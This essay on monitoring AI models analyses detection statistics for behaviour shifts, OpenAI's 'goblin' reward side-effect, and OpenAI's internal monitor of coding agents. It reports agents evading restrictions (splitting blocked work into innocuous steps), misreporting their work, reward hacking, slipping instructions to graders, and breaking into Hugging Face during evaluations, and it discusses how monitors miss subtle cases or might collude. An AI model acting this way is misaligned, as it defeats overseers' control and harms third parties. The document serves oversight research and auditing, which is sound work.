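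The stray characters would have been easy to catch. Suppose a million answers to English prompts normally include 10 with Thai or Chinese characters, perhaps because the user asked for a translation, and a fault raises this to 100. That is a rise of 28 standard deviations. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. It also promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing fault would affect the evaluations too.

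### Claude Code in 2026

Users complained about Claude again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to three changes in the company's own software:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a fault that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning if the user had left a session idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
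- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Many employees used a different version of the software from the public one, and the deletion fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. If that means 3 percentage points from a baseline of 80%, the drop is only 1.7 sigma in a test with 500 tasks.

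These changes did not affect the API, the service through which other companies' programs use Claude. An outside node that tested the model through the API, as in the studies of commercial endpoints, would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

Customers' own records were more informative. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ (2026). She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of studying it first. A monitor could track this, for example, by the average number of files read before the first edit. The sample is large even if each session counts as one observation. The main doubt is whether the work in those sessions had also changed. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, though InfoQ finds that the symptoms match closely.

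### Where the goblins came from

The third change was mostly harmless, and OpenAI had the data to detect it from the beginning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming and seems not to have pursued the cause for several months.

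After GPT-5.4 came out, both OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger rise. This time OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) = 78.

People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games, so this figure doesn't prove that training was responsible. OpenAI's next comparison is better evidence. It compared the rewards for answers with and without the creature words, using answers to the same tasks from training. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest that fits this percentage is 21, with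 16 in favour. Even with only 21 datasets, a reward equally likely to favour either kind of answer would favour the creature words in 16 or more only 1.3% of the time.

The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in those answers during training, although only answers with the prompt received the reward. OpenAI attributes the spread to developers reusing a model's answers as examples for further training. If some well-rewarded answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them more often. OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

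OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count, and removed the reward. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, despite having no Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so the company added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) reports that after the April launch, people using the model with OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents, noticed that it kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. Others found the instruction, and the resulting attention seems to have prompted OpenAI's explanation, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

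### Finding one word among 50,000

OpenAI published relative increases but no absolute rate, so a worked example needs an assumption. Suppose that 100 in every million answers contained "goblin" before GPT-5.1. A rise of 175% makes that 275. If the answers are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about √100, or 10, and the rise is

(275 − 100)/10 = 17.5 sigma.

If the word to look for weren't known in advance, a monitor would have to test every word. For 50,000 words and a 5% chance of any false alarm, the Bonferroni threshold is about 4.9 sigma, or 149 answers (154 with the exact Poisson distribution). The count of 275 is far above both thresholds.

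The rise remains large under less favourable assumptions. If the baseline also came from a sample of one million answers, the rise would be 12.4 sigma. Mentions of goblins may also cluster within conversations. One person who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour reported goblins in every other reply of a conversation. If instead we assume that every conversation with the word contained five such answers, sigma would be √5 times as large and the rise would be 7.8 sigma.

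The KL divergence for whether an answer contains "goblin" is only about 0.0001, a hundredth of the value for the earlier shift in refusals, so a node would need about 120,000 answers for an even chance of an alarm at the corrected threshold. OpenAI would collect those very quickly, but the shop's node, at 500 replies an hour, would need ten days. A node must also count individual words to detect the change.

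Splitting the traffic by personality would have helped even more. The overall rate when OpenAI found that mentions were concentrated in Nerdy is unknown, but if it was 275 in a million, 1,000 Nerdy responses would have contained about 7 mentions, and 1,000 other responses about 0.1. But this split would have been useless for GPT-5.5, which had the habit without the Nerdy personality.

Arena, a website where people compare models, confirmed the trend from its own traffic, but outsiders with little data had much less success. The forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an hour of probing, with ten answers per model to each question. Asked for a creature that starts with "G", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" five times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. In an open conversation about fantasy, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each in ten answers and the later models never did. The post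 took these results as evidence that a training reward was not the cause, which turned out to be wrong.

Ten answers were far too few. At a rate of 275 in a million, the chance of at least one goblin in ten ordinary answers is about 0.3%, and a 95% chance would take almost 11,000 answers. The questions also measured only which creature a model names when asked for one, and a model that never names a goblin then may still use one in every metaphor for a software bug.

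### Harmless changes would raise the alarm too

The word was easy to detect, but running this test on every word after every update would also detect practically every other change of style. Some of these changes are deliberate. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI made its GPT-5.5 Instant model more conversational (Mirchandani, 2026, *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*). *AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found that the word choice of successive Claude models had moved closer to human writing, while that of GPT models had moved further away.

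Common words would cause most of the alarms, because a large sample makes the test extremely sensitive to them. In a million answers, a word that normally occurs in 10% of them would cross the 4.9-sigma threshold if its frequency rose to 10.15%. If an update changed the use of just 2% of the vocabulary by enough to cross the threshold, the engineers would get 1,000 correct alarms, and "goblin" would be one of them. The Bonferroni correction can't filter these out, because it protects against chance variation and these changes are real.

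Longer answers can also cause false alarms. If a new model's answers are 30% longer, a rare word has about 30% more opportunities to appear, which would raise the goblin count from 100 to 130 without any change in style. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting for length. They also recommend finding suspicious words in one sample and testing them in another, so that a word that stood out by chance isn't confirmed by the same data. In the second sample, the engineers need to correct only for the words they selected.

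They could then rank the words by relative increase, which would put a word that had almost tripled near the top, and leave out answers to prompts that already mention goblins. Somebody would still have to read examples, and Wu and colleagues propose measuring both the share of responses that contain a pattern and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary. If the reader judged 200 of the 275 goblin mentions unnecessary, the second rate would be 200 in a million. For "frog", the first rate might rise while the second stayed near zero. Checking 50 examples of each of the 20 fastest-growing words means reading 1,000 answers per update, which is feasible for a developer but a lot of work for a shop.

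The effort may be worthwhile even for a harmless word like "goblin", because the count was evidence that a reward intended for one personality had altered the whole model. A reward that favoured something harmful could do the same. It would also be a mistake to stop investigating when the count falls, since OpenAI's instruction to Codex could suppress the word without changing what the model had learned. The instruction may also have had side effects. In the forum post's test, adding the Codex prompt changed GPT-5.5's answers from calling goblins bad ten times out of ten to calling them good every time.

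## Reports from monitors in production use

Besides its post-mortems of single episodes, OpenAI reported in March 2026 on a monitor that continuously reads the work of the coding agents its own employees use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) calls the disclosure a rare look at how a leading developer oversees its internal agents.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

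The agents can access some of OpenAI's internal systems. They can read the code of the safeguards that restrict them, and in some cases they could try to change it. The monitor, which runs on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, receives the whole session, including the messages, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call and its result. In the *Terminal Wrench* experiment, access to the reasoning nearly doubled the share of hacks caught. The monitor gives each session a category and a severity level, and sends suspicious cases to OpenAI's safety and security staff.

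The monitor finishes its review within 30 minutes of the end of a session. If an agent deleted a database one hour into a six-hour session, staff might not hear about it for five and a half hours. OpenAI hopes to eventually check risky actions before agents carry them out.

Shapiro (2026) relays how often OpenAI found each kind of behaviour. The article, *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, was written with help from an AI model.

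| OpenAI's label | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Common (under 1% of traffic) | Working around restrictions, misreporting what the agent did, hiding doubts that appear in its reasoning |
| Uncommon | Asking for unnecessary confirmations, reward hacking |
| Rare but severe | Sending data to unapproved services, destructive actions such as deleting stored data |
| Very rare | Obeying instructions hidden in retrieved data, trying to slip instructions to a monitor or grader |
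| Seen only in artificial tests | Deliberate underperformance, sabotage, scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) |

In one case, an agent got the message "Access is denied" and suspected that security software was blocking it. It split its work into small steps so that no single step would look suspicious. A monitor that judged each command separately could easily have missed this. The agent eventually found a permitted solution. OpenAI found that the developer's instructions had encouraged the workaround, and rewrote them. Similar cases became less frequent but did not stop.

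### A thousand alerts in five months

The monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions in five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those were tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

Neither IT Brief UK nor Shapiro gives a false positive rate, but the counts put an upper limit on it. If the monitor reviewed 20 million sessions and all 1,000 moderate alerts were wrong, the false positive rate for those alerts would be 0.005%, compared with 2.2% for Gemini in the RH-Detect experiment. (If a typical conversation contained ten of the recorded sessions, the limit would be 0.05% of conversations.) A monitor of rare behaviour needs a rate this low, as the earlier calculation for a million transcripts showed, but a threshold strict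 enough to achieve it may also miss many bad sessions.

The limit doesn't apply to less severe flags, which could be far more numerous. If they made up 0.5% of traffic, there would be 100,000 of them in 20 million sessions.

The precision of the moderate alerts is also unknown. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 were staff tests. If reviewers confirmed 100 of the other 400, precision in real use would be 25%, and if they confirmed 360, it would be 90%.

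### How OpenAI looked for misses

OpenAI compared the monitor's flags with problems that employees had reported through other channels. The monitor had flagged all of these, as well as others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports, which neither account gives. If there were 20, the monitor could still miss up to 14% of such cases, at 95% confidence, compared with 3% if there were 100.

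Employees also tend to report what is easy to notice. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If every fish in the second catch is marked, the calculation implies that the first catch included every fish in the lake. But if small fish slip through both nets, the estimate leaves them out and can be far too low.

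Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions, and the misbehavior is obvious in 100 of them and subtle in the other 900. A monitor that catches all the obvious cases and 300 of the subtle ones misses 60% of the total. If employees notice only the obvious cases, the monitor will still have caught every case they report.

OpenAI also ran a test in which an agent tried to hide sabotage in changes to the company's code. The monitor got a perfect score, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test was easier than real use in several ways and that it cannot yet confidently measure the false negative rate on real traffic. Shapiro adds that the company plans to test whether the monitor would collude with the agent it watches, which is a reasonable concern when both models come from the same company.

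The absence of top-severity alerts is hard to interpret without a false negative rate. If the monitor caught every case of scheming, finding none in 20 million sessions would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about 1 in 7 million. If it caught only one case in ten, the limit would be about 1 in 700,000, and if it couldn't recognise scheming, the absence of alerts would put no limit on the rate.

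### Nine days to trace a breach

OpenAI reported that the monitor covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest was in custom or local setups. That figure includes only coding sessions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of the agents' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitors of written reasoning were not running on those tests. The monitor could therefore have covered all coding traffic and still missed the breach.

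The dates below come from that post and from OpenAI's longer technical report, both published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised communication and internet access by agents in training |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an evaluation but advise that the run need not stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
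| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own agents |

OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents nine days after it started and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

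More alarms might not have shortened the delay, because OpenAI had not acted decisively on earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. In its post, OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have". The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the unauthorised communication, or did not understand its importance, when they dealt with a related security problem in early July.

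METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to find solutions online, but the attack was reward hacking under either explanation.

This is consistent with what OpenAI had reported in March, when it found agents too willing to work around restrictions but no sign of motives beyond the task. An agent can do serious damage even when it is only trying to get a better score, so the lack of other motives isn't reassuring, and a severe alert shouldn't require signs of hostility or self-preservation.

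### More monitoring and a 30-minute limit

After the breach, OpenAI began to require monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part. For models in the class of Astra, its next major model at the time, the requirement covers all use with tools.

OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. According to its technical report, it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding worrying activity. The most severe alerts go to staff on call at any hour. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so a pause should come at most about an hour after detection. OpenAI is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

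The 30-minute rule may matter more than the wider coverage because it reverses the default. In June, staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they could let a run continue after a severe alert only if they had good evidence that the alert was false. This would cause some unnecessary pauses. If the monitor sent ten false severe alerts a month and staff could clear eight of them in time, there would be two such pauses a month. OpenAI would probably accept that if the alternative were another breach.

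OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents' reasoning was often explicit. But the company also writes that it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour when reviewing past sessions. If the current monitor includes those improvements, testing it on the same incident could overstate how well it would detect a new one. A fairer test would use a different incident and also count false alarms in ordinary sessions.

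### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is when people get so many false alarms that they stop taking alarms seriously. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about seven a day. If each took half an hour, they would take about three and a half hours of staff time a day, which several teams could easily manage. Wider monitoring will add to the load, and the same staff may also get alerts from ordinary security tools.

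Staff read the June alert, investigated and found the source, but then misjudged how serious it was, so the case isn't good evidence of alarm fatigue. Fewer alerts might have given them more time to think, but a clear rule about when to stop a run would probably have helped more.

In the NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues mention "alert fatigue" only when discussing users. Participants in their workshops expected people to ignore automatic requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. A shop that used such surveys to measure its chatbot's quality would hear mostly from unhappy customers.

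A developer can measure reviewer fatigue by recording how long alerts wait and how often reviewers dismiss one without opening the transcript. It can also plant known bad transcripts among the real alerts. If the monitor catches 90% of bad sessions but reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of the correct alarms, together they catch only 63%. If this combined catch rate falls in busy weeks, that is evidence of fatigue and a reason to raise the threshold or hire more reviewers.

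### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues give a broader view of monitoring than any single company can. In April and May 2025, they held three workshops: one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. These add up to 216, though the report gives a total of over 250. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The team also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and adding others from citations and participants' suggestions.

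The report came out in March 2026, but its literature search ended in June 2025, before OpenAI's monitor started. Its findings are also opinions from people interested enough to attend, so they show which problems practitioners worry about, but not how often those problems occur.

The report divides monitoring into six categories.

| Category | What it checks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers for comparison may be late, expensive or unavailable |
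| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Usage records don't reliably show what users intended |
| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | A model may behave differently when it knows that someone is monitoring it |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Many organisations don't check for violations of their terms of service |
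| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system has wide effects on people | Harm spread over thousands of people may not be visible in any individual case |

Rao and colleagues accept that the categories overlap. For example, Anthropic's misdirected requests were an operational fault, but users experienced them as a loss of functionality. GPT-4o's flattery belongs under human factors, which made up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the papers. The report suggests researchers may have neglected this area.

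Many participants were unsure about basic methods. Some found it unclear what to monitor, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Another complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. That complaint seems justified, because many thresholds in use don't account for sample size.

Participants also asked whether anyone had established baselines for performance, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. The report doesn't propose any values. Since the right threshold depends on the amount of data and how much harm a missed problem would do, a procedure for setting it would be more useful than a single value.

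Reports are also hard to compare because "AI incident" has no settled definition, and each public incident database uses its own criteria. If one company reports 12 incidents and another reports 40, the second may be using a broader definition. OpenAI's severity levels have the same problem, since another developer might classify the agent that split its work into small steps as severe or minor.

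One participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures. Rao and colleagues also found few incentives to share information. Incident reports can expose a company to legal claims or reveal trade secrets, and activity logs may contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent.

### What an outside check would need

A developer's own report can be good evidence that something happened, especially when it embarrasses the developer. OpenAI had little reason to invent the June alert or the nine-day delay. Self-reported data are much weaker evidence of how often something happens, because the company chooses what to count and publish, and they are weaker still as evidence that something never happens.

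METR's investigation shows how much access outside investigators can get when a company cooperates. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a more complete set.

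The terms still limited what the investigators could establish. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for improvement, so METR didn't verify how long OpenAI took to trace the breach, or the claim that the current monitor would have caught the agents in time.

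To verify the monitor's error rates, an outsider would need a random sample of its alerts, including those staff had dismissed. Reading 200 of them would give the precision to within about 7 percentage points. Misses are harder to measure. If 1 in 10,000 unflagged sessions contained serious misbehaviour, the outsider would have to read about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

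Testers could measure the monitor's catch rate with less work by planting known cases in the traffic. If the monitor caught 285 of 300, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 92% to 97%. That result would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the testers planted, so they should still read some unflagged sessions, starting with those that scored just below the threshold. They would also need a list of everything the company runs, including what it doesn't monitor. An audit limited to coding sessions in June would have missed the evaluations that led to the breach.

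An outsider would also need access to a model's training to find out why it misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to run classifiers over training data to see how often similar incidents occurred during training. It also wants experiments that remove parts of the data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. An independent network such as 0G's would have none of this access unless developers agreed to provide it.

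Outside investigators also need some protection from the company's displeasure. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.
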